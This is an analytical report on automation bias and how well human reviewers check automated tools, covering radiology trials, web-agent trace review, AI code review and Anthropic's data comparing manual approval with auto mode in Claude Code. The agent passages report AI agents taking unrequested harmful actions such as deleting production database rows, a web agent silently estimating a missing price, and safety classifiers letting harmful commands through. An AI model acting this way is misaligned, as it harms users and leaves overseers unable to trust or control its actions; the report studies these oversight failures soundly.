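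People who comply too little ignore some of the tool's correct alerts. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, people left many alarms unanswered when most of them were false. Alberdi and colleagues describe how this "cry wolf" effect can occur within a single mammogram. If software marks a real cancer and surrounds it with obviously false marks, a radiologist may conclude that the marks on that image mean nothing. False marks also take time to dismiss, leaving less time to search the rest of the image. Even people who don't trust a tool at all can therefore make more mistakes with it than without it, including on items the tool got right.

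Some reliance is reasonable, because an item that Tool B passed calls for a higher threshold than one it flagged, as explained earlier. Suppose that a miss costs as much as 44 false alarms and that the people from the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.81, judge independently of the tool. The cost rule gives their best threshold for each group of items:

| Items | β | Faulty items to flag | Sound items to flag |
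|---|---|---|---|
| All items, without the tool | 2.25 | 68% | 8.8% |
| Items Tool B flagged | 0.13 | 98% | 59% |
| Items Tool B passed | 14.3 | 28% | 0.9% |

People who would catch 68% of faulty items on their own should therefore catch only 28% of the faulty items that Tool B passes. Catching more would mean flagging too many sound items. Overall, they would detect 87% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, which is better than Tool B alone (85% and 5%). Researchers who look only at the tool's mistakes will find omission errors even among people who use the tool perfectly. To show that people rely on the tool too much, researchers also need to measure how well people perform when it is right.

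### Wrong advice in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

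| Radiologists | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow advice that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

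The drop in accuracy is an imprecise measure of the harm the advice did. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't have the radiologists rate the mammograms without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, accuracy would have been lower on them anyway. A wrong rating also doesn't always change what happens to the patient, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same follow-up.

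Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm. Without the software, the three inexperienced radiologists rated 63% of these spots "certainly not" an aneurysm. With it, they gave only 23% that rating and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three very experienced radiologists gave 63% of the spots that rating in both conditions.

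The software still helped overall. Sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The inexperienced radiologists gained the most, with their sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%. Their false-alarm rate also rose, from 19% to 34%, though this could have been due to chance. Under the equal-spread model, lowering their threshold by that much would have raised their sensitivity to about 83%. The rest of the improvement suggests better discrimination, although the software also led them to order unnecessary scans.

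People can comply with a false alarm for legal reasons as well as from distrust of their own judgement. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the legal consequences if it turned out to be real. Training people to recognise aneurysms would not remove that legal pressure.

Kim and colleagues chose their scans to study false alarms, so their study provides little evidence about omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, and the radiologists also looked at these cases less. This suggests that they searched less thoroughly because the AI hadn't marked anything. Alberdi and colleagues describe another possible cause of omission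 errors, in which people see the suspicious spot but require stronger evidence because the tool hasn't marked it. Asking people to search every part of the image would only help with incomplete searches.

### How well a person and a tool should do together

Sorkin and Woods applied signal detection theory to a person and an automated monitor in 1985. Their analysis allowed the two sources of evidence to overlap, for example because both react to the same blurred edge. In the simplest case there is no overlap, and Gan and Gan use this as a benchmark:

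assisted d′² = unaided d′² + tool's own d′²

To see why, suppose someone adds their own evidence, weighted by w₁, to the tool's score, weighted by w₂. If each source has a standard deviation of 1, the humps for the combined evidence are w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ apart, and each has a standard deviation of √(w₁² + w₂²). The distance divided by the standard deviation reaches its maximum, √(d₁² + d₂²), when each source's weight is proportional to its d′.

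In Gan and Gan's example, people have a d′² of 2.71 on their own and the tool has a d′² of 6.25. Together they should reach a d′² of 8.96, or a d′ of 2.99. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean of the distribution for sound items, so the detection rate is Φ(2.99 − 1.645), or 91%.

| | d′² | d′ | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 2.71 | 1.65 | 50% |
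| Tool alone | 6.25 | 2.50 | 80% |
| Together, independent evidence | 8.96 | 2.99 | 91% |
| Together, correlation of 0.5 | 6.46 | 2.54 | 82% |

Suppose that people using the tool actually detect 80%. The tool would have detected just as many without them, so their reviews add nothing to detection at this false-alarm rate. An organisation that compares the 80% only with people's unaided rate will miss this, because it will see a rise of 30 percentage points and conclude that people and the tool work well together.

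The 11-point shortfall from the benchmark may be due to automation bias, but it could also have other causes. The last row of the table shows what happens if the person's evidence and the tool's score have a correlation of 0.5 among sound items and among faulty ones. The formula is then

assisted d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. With this much overlap, even perfect use of both sources would detect only 82%, so an observed 80% would be close to the best possible result. To estimate the correlation, an evaluator can have people rate the cases without the tool and compare their ratings with its scores, separately for the faulty and sound cases.

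Gan and Gan note that the benchmark also assumes people see a graded score. If they see only "flagged" or "passed", they can't tell a borderline alert from an obvious one. With the best thresholds from the earlier table, people using Tool B's yes-or-no verdicts would detect 87% of faults at a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. With its scores, they could detect 93% at the same false-alarm rate. An organisation could close this gap by showing the score, even if people trusted the tool no more or less than before.

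Small tests can't measure the shortfall well. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, a detection rate of 80% at 5% false alarms gives a d′ of 2.49 with a margin of error of 0.50, so the benchmark of 2.99 is at the upper limit of that margin. With 400 of each, the margin is 0.25. The benchmark has its own margin of error because it depends on two other measurements.

### Teams that do no better than the tool

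In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 American physicians looked for abnormalities in 750 ultrasound images, 250 of which showed one. Each physician read every image with and without an AI tool, at least 28 days apart. With the tool, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.689 to 0.909, detection rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, false alarms fell from 19.3% to 12.1%, and the time per image fell from 40 to 23 seconds. Because detection and false alarms both improved, a change in the physicians' threshold for calling an image abnormal can't explain the result.

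The tool's verdict differed from the reference verdict in 12% of cases. The physicians using it were wrong about 11.9% of the time, so they seem to have been about as accurate as the tool alone. This comparison is rough, because Morisset and colleagues may have counted the tool's errors differently from the physicians'. But it fits with the physicians accepting most of the tool's mistakes, including 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms.

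The physicians lost little accuracy by following the tool this closely. Their unaided d′ was only about 0.97, while the tool's 88% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.35. Even combining their own judgement with the tool's perfectly would have raised accuracy only to about 90%. If they had weighted the two equally, they would have done no better than the tool alone. Equal weighting makes a team worse than the tool alone whenever the person's d′ is less than about 41% of the tool's.

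The study probably also overstates how much the tool's judgement contributed. The physicians didn't know which eight abnormalities the study covered. With the tool, they saw a verdict on each one relevant to the image, so the tool also worked as a checklist. A third group with the checklist but no verdicts would have separated the two effects. Sonio, which makes the tool, was also involved in the study.

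People can also do much worse than the tool by using it too little. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. They scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. These scores measure reasoning through a case, so the d′ formula doesn't apply directly. But the physicians would have scored much higher if they had followed the model, so too much deference can't explain their lower scores.

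*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that such shortfalls were common. On average, people using AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The meta-analysis covers older AI systems, and the later studies are mixed. The ultrasound physicians roughly matched their tool, and the physicians with GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone. Kim and colleagues' radiologists improved with AI, but the study doesn't show whether they did better than the software alone. To find out whether its own reviewers add anything, an organisation needs to test the people, the tool and the combination on the same cases, because an average over different tasks doesn't show this.

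### Wrong verdicts from a machine and from a colleague

None of these experiments shows that people defer to a machine more than they would to a person. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether they do, using mammograms from 220 women with 95 cancers among them. A first reader, either an AI program or one of five radiologists, marked suspicious areas. One of four other radiologists then confirmed or dismissed the marks and could add more. The researchers chose at random whether the AI or a person went first and whether to tell the second reader which it was, and all marks looked the same.

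The second readers were better at correcting the AI than at correcting a colleague. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI had read first as when a colleague had. Most of this difference came from second readers dismissing the AI's false alarms. Automation bias may therefore be partly a tendency to follow any earlier opinion, and people may follow a colleague's opinion even more readily than an AI's.

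The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless lumps. If radiologists' false alarms more often involved lumps, they would have been harder to correct regardless of who made them. It would help to settle this if we compared how often second readers corrected the AI and people when they didn't know the source, because distrust of the AI couldn't then affect their decisions.

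Second readers didn't correct enough of the AI's mistakes to make up for its higher error rate. The AI alone had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists who read first, at about the same sensitivity. The final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when the AI read first (d′ = 1.87) and 85.0% when a radiologist did (d′ = 2.30). Across both kinds of first reader, second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed and dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms, but they also dismissed 13 correct findings of cancer.

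### Checking the work of a computer-using agent

A web-browsing agent gives people much more to check than a mark on a scan does. It may visit dozens of pages before answering, and it usually leaves a record of its steps, called a trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, to test whether people can find errors in these traces. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental system from Microsoft.

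In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Others had doubts but decided not to check. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and trusted it anyway.

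The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited answer linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited answer | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
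| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, and each percentage is based on at most 24 judgements, so these differences are only suggestive. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. A flowchart makes it easy to see that a plan was sensible, but not that the agent misread a price.

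The third study built the checklist into the full trace and compared the result with the original interface. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, and two of each four were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came from no longer rejecting two correct answers.

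It did help them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green ticks may have contributed. A tick is a verdict that a requirement was met, and some ticks were wrong because the researchers based them on what the agent claimed to have done.

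The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in detection. Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the interfaces.

### Remedies and how well they work

The evidence that training helps is weak. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes. Afterwards they made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. Someone who remembers the warning can stop and check an alert, but nothing reminds them to check when the tool raises no alert. Pairs were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error. According to Gan and Gan's summary, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that automation bias also affects experts and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. In a more recent review, Sánchez describes a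 trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, but classes most evidence of harm from relying on AI as preliminary.

Holding people responsible for their decisions has also had little effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable pilots were for their performance in a flight simulator and found no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the result doesn't show that an organisation could produce the same effect with a rule.

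Telling people where a verdict comes from may help. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether that reader was an AI or a person, and in 13.6% when they didn't. The researchers randomly assigned whether second readers had this information, so the result is better evidence than the pilots' reports. Providing the information is also easy, though most people who use an automated tool already know they are using one.

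Another common proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the tool's. This should prevent a wrong verdict from influencing the first judgement, but Alberdi and colleagues give two reasons why it might not reduce errors. The extra step takes time, which may leave less for the search. People may also set a higher threshold for reporting a problem the first time because they expect the tool to catch whatever they let through. Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the software's marks first, which may have increased the software's influence, but they had no comparison group that judged first.

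Recording first judgements also gives the organisation an estimate of unaided detection on every item. If people come to treat the first judgement as a formality, the estimate will be too low. The organisation could detect this by comparing the estimate with people's performance in sessions where they know the tool is off.

Showing evidence instead of a verdict has mixed results. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, it made people faster but didn't help them catch more wrong answers. Caper, described earlier, gave better results by showing a command's actual effects to an automated checker. This suggests evidence is most useful when it comes from somewhere other than the agent's own account, but nobody has tested Caper's evidence on people in the same way.

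An organisation can also test how people respond to wrong verdicts by planting some among the tool's real ones, either flagging an item known to be sound or removing the flag from an item known to be faulty. Someone has to intercept these items before a wrong decision takes effect. Other reviewers should check the same items without seeing any verdict. If they catch 70% of the faulty items and people who see the tool's false "passed" verdict catch 40%, that verdict has lowered detection by 30 percentage points. The organisation shouldn't aim to reduce this drop to zero, since some reliance is reasonable when a tool seldom misses anything.

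Planting wrong advice can change how people behave. For every 10,000 items, Tool B raises 580 alerts, of which 14.7% are real. Adding 20 false flags lowers this to 14.2%, a change too small to notice. But adding 20 hidden faults to the items the tool passes would raise the share of those items that are faulty from 0.16% to 0.37%. People who found these faults would have good reason to search more carefully, and the test would overestimate how many of the tool's real misses they catch. Spreading the planted faults over a longer period reduces this problem.

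Planted wrong advice is better established as a way to measure automation bias than as a way to reduce it. Regular exposure to planted mistakes may not make people more vigilant. Skitka's students knew that their monitor made mistakes, and even overestimated how many, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

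## What happened when tools took over checking in real work

A tool can outperform people on a shared set of cases and still make the overall check worse once an organisation uses it. Running the tool on stored cases doesn't test how people in real work act on its alerts, settle disagreements between it and a colleague, or cope with any extra work it makes possible.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. On its own, the AI tool had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the four consultants. But when the consultants used the tool, they detected 70.5% of cancers instead of 68.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study only tested individual readers with one tool. In a screening programme, there is usually a second reader,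 someone has to decide whether to call the woman back, and fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

Testing the whole process also requires outcome data that show what the process missed. Breast screening has the best evidence because cancer registries record tumours whether or not screening found them.

### Early computer-aided detection

American clinics began using software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms after the regulator approved it in 1998. In laboratory studies, the software had marked cancers that radiologists had overlooked. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared clinics' results before and after they adopted it. Detection rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been chance. False alarms rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, which was very unlikely to be chance. These rates give a d′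 of 2.15 before and 2.13 after, so the radiologists seem to have lowered their threshold without getting better at recognising cancer. Biopsies increased by about a fifth.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied 271 radiologists in a later period, when clinics had had more time to get used to the software, and still found no benefit. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and false-alarm rates were 8.4% and 8.6%. Neither study assigned the software at random, but together they make a large benefit unlikely.

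The laboratory studies credited the software with every cancer it marked. In a clinic, a mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. A radiologist who has to dismiss as many false marks as Gadala's calculation implies will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

### Replacing one of two readers

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Difficult or disputed cases go to arbitration, a meeting where radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, examined what would happen if AI replaced one of the two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and the AI could send a case to arbitration even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the researchers compare one radiologist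 plus AI with two radiologists for the same 55,581 women.

One radiologist plus AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists, an increase of about 4%, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. But the combination also sent more cases to arbitration, because an AI and a radiologist tend to disagree more often than two radiologists do. In the double-reading study described earlier, Sossavi and colleagues found that the second reader disagreed with the first in 7% of readings when the first was a radiologist and 20% when it was the AI. Each disagreement takes more of radiologists' time, so replacing one of two readers with AI saves less than half the work.

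In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists didn't know what the AI had found, so the study can't show how they would read scans if they knew that the AI was the only other reader. Comparing the cancers found also leaves out any that the two radiologists and the AI all missed.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a trial at four sites in south-west Sweden, was the first to randomly assign women to breast screening with or without AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer divided 105,934 women into two groups after their mammograms were taken. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

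In the other group, the AI software Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks showing the suspicious spots, but were told to do so only at the end of their reading.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
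|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. (Screening researchers call the number per 1,000 the cancer detection rate, but it is a share of all women screened, not of those with cancer.) The false-alarm rate was about 1.5% in both groups, so a lower threshold can't explain the additional cancers. Arbitration hardly increased, probably because the AI's output informed a radiologist's single decision instead of counting as a separate one.

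A computer assigned the women at random, so the two groups should have contained about the same number of cancers. Comparisons with earlier patients lack this advantage. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which detection rose with AI from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but the comparison group came from an earlier period, so other changes over time could have contributed. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they couldn't choose the AI sessions when they felt tired.

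Another strength of the trial is that it kept women in the AI group even when the AI failed to score their examinations, which happened with 368 examinations (0.7%). A laboratory test would probably have left those cases out.

But a trial of a whole procedure can't show which part of it worked. The improvement could have come from the risk scores, the marks or an instruction to recall women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists flag high-risk examinations more readily and low-risk ones less readily, the two-threshold strategy described earlier. The radiologists also knew when they were using AI, and might have read those mammograms more carefully. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk category, so they didn't follow the AI blindly.

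The effect may also have grown during the trial. Sánchez reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, an increase of about 20%. The final increase was 29%, which implies an increase of around 60% among the remaining 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the tool, but the last group had so few cancers that the larger increase could be due to chance. An organisation that tests a tool for only a few weeks may measure its effect while staff are still learning to use it.

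### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. The number of these cancers is the closest thing screening has to a count of misses, so *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls the interval cancer rate a key indicator of a programme's quality.

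Not every interval cancer is a miss, though. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* notes that around 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, and that some weren't there at screening and grew quickly afterwards, while others don't show up on a mammogram. To separate these from real misses, radiologists can look again at the earlier images. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, did this for 429 women and sorted the images into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those where the readers should have seen the cancer. This kind of review can overstate the number of misses, because a faint shadow is easier to see when the radiologist knows that a cancer appeared later.

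*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, including two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference may well be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced it as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The researchers designed the trial to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%, and it did. That result is useful because radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

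Detecting a change in a rare outcome takes a very large trial. MASAI would have needed about 560,000 women for a 12% reduction in interval cancers to be just statistically significant. Interval cancers that nobody could have detected also make the measured reduction smaller. If half of the control group's 93 interval cancers were undetectable, the AI group's 11 fewer cases would be a reduction of about 24% in those that screening could have caught, but the measured reduction would still be 12%.

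Interval cancers are also valuable as test cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. If only a 10 counts as a flag, it missed half as many of them. But it gave a 10 to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version. An evaluator who tested the update only on cancers that radiologists had already found would not have seen that the improvement didn't extend to the cancers they had missed.

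### Harmless cancers counted as gains

Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity was 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355 cancers) and 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420). They calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. The two groups were nearly the same size and should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

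Some of the 65 were probably cancers that would have surfaced more than two years later, so the control group had them too but nobody had noticed them yet. Others may have been harmless, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that does the woman no good. The detection rates depend heavily on which explanation is right:

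| Assumption about the 65 extra cancers | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Published calculation | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| All would have surfaced later | 80.5% | 62.4% |
| All were harmless, so none count | 76.9% | 73.8% |

AI's advantage could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 18 percentage points. Random assignment doesn't settle this, because it makes the groups comparable without showing which cancers were dangerous. A biopsy can confirm that a cancer is real, but not that it would have harmed the patient.

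The types of cancer provide some evidence about how dangerous the additional cancers were. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers are more likely to be harmless, but the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers than the control group. It also had 16 invasive cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the control group. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

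*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasiveness is evidence against overdiagnosis, but a programme could find small tumours that haven't spread either by catching dangerous cancers early or by picking up harmless ones. A later fall in advanced cancers among the women screened with AI would be better evidence. Screening found similar numbers of cancers larger than 2 cm with AI (44) and without it (48).

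The same problem can arise in other kinds of checking. If an automated code reviewer finds hundreds of real bugs in a feature that nobody uses, it catches more bugs without reducing the company's failures.

MASAI's results also come from one AI product, one make of mammography machine and one country, where radiologists recall few women. A programme with a higher recall rate or less experienced readers would need to run its own trial.

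### Code review at a company that doubled its output

No trial of similar quality exists for the other handovers described here. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of a handover in software. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. The company reached it in the tenth month. By then, AI tools were writing about 90% of the changes.

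The company's total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review:

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

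The percentages understate how much the process changed. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review. Each reviewer also approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before, while commenting on about the same number. This doesn't prove that people were reading less carefully, since a reviewer may read a change closely and approve it without comment, but they had about twice as many changes to review.

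He and colleagues looked for a drop in quality and found none. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85% over the period they used to measure the doubling. Even a steady merge rate, like any approval rate, would be weak evidence of quality, especially since the company had just replaced many of the reviewers.

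### What the revert rate leaves out

A revert records a fault only if review missed it, someone later noticed it, and that person decided to undo the change. In symbols, if b is the share of changes that are faulty, D is the detection rate of review and r is the share of missed faults that end in a revert, then

revert rate = b × (1 − D) × r

The rate can therefore stay flat while detection gets worse. Here is an invented example with 1,000 changes before and after a switch to automated review:

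| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 100 | 100 |
| Caught in review | 60 | 40 |
| Missed | 40 | 60 |
| Missed, then reverted | 20 | 20 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |

Review now misses 50% more faults, but r has fallen from a half to a third, so the revert rate is the same. r could well fall when fewer people read the code, because nobody might recognise the fault, or the developer might ask an AI tool to repair it instead of undoing the whole change. If the company also makes 3.1 times as many changes, the number of missed faults rises from 40 to 186 while the revert rate stays the same.

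A better check would count repairs as well as reverts. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many changes overall. That would raise the share of changes that fix bugs from about 14% to 20%. The increase might mean that the new code had more faults, or that AI had made it easier to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. Part of the increase is due to how they classified changes. They relied mainly on titles, and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify.

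They also tested whether developers had to fix AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the 7 or 14 days after such a change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. This test would miss fixes by colleagues, fixes in other repositories, and faults that took more than two weeks to surface, and security holes often take much longer than that.

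He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and their data support that. They also say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The data can't show whether automated review detects as many faults as the human review it replaced, because the company changed how its code was written and how it was reviewed at the same time. If AI tools wrote better code than people had, automated review could have missed a larger share of the faults without letting more of them through.

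A company could separate the two by using MASAI's design. It would send every change to the automated reviewer, randomly choose some for human review as well, and count the failures that engineers trace to each group. Serious failures are rare, so the trial would need many changes, but this company made nearly 200,000 in 28 months.

### Serious harm in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use as well as in its study of 1,053 testers. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model then graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database counted as a 7 on the severity scale of 0 to 10.

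Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. This comparison has an important advantage over the tester study, because the users were working on their own projects and the harm was real.

But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. Anthropic recommends that people manually review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, the sessions most likely to damage a production database will be manual ones, and manual approval will look worse even if it is the better check. Self-selection could also make auto mode look worse, since people may turn it on for long tasks, which give the agent more opportunities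 to do harm.

The use of flagged sessions creates another problem, because both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose that the two modes are equally dangerous, and that the safety systems flag every harmful session:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
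| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if, for example, the safety systems also flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous command. Anthropic would then be dividing the same number of harmful sessions by a total that included more false alarms. An organisation needs to know the share of all sessions that were harmful, but Anthropic doesn't report this or the number of flagged sessions. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, the difference of 3.9 percentage points would have a margin of error of 1.8 points, but with 100 it would be 5.6.

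The grading may also favour auto mode. Auto mode's classifier sometimes treats a vague request as permission and lets a harmful action through. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record the harm as something the user asked for, and the session won't count against auto mode. People could check this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode the user had chosen.

The 6.3% doesn't measure how well people check the commands they read, because many users had standing rules that skipped the prompts. In some of the manual sessions, nobody may have seen the harmful command. The comparison covers the two settings as people use them, which is the right comparison for choosing a default.

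Anthropic could have run a stronger test before making auto mode the default in August, by giving the new default to a random half of accounts a few weeks early and comparing the rate of serious harm across all sessions in the two halves. Some users would have switched modes, but that wouldn't have biased the comparison between the two defaults if Anthropic had counted them in their original half, as MASAI did with the women whose scans the AI failed to score.

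## Estimating what the tool misses once it is running

Few organisations have anything like a cancer registry that would show which faulty items got through. Once a tool is running, staff usually examine only the items it flags, which makes the tool seem better than it is. Suppose Tool B, which detects 85% of faulty items and flags 5% of sound ones, checks 10,000 items, of which 375 are faulty. It flags 800 items, and staff confirm that 319 of them are faulty. The other 56 faulty items are among the 9,200 that it passed. If nobody examines those, the records will show 319 hits and no misses, a detection rate of 100%. If customers complain about 10 of the 56, the rate will still appear to be 97%.

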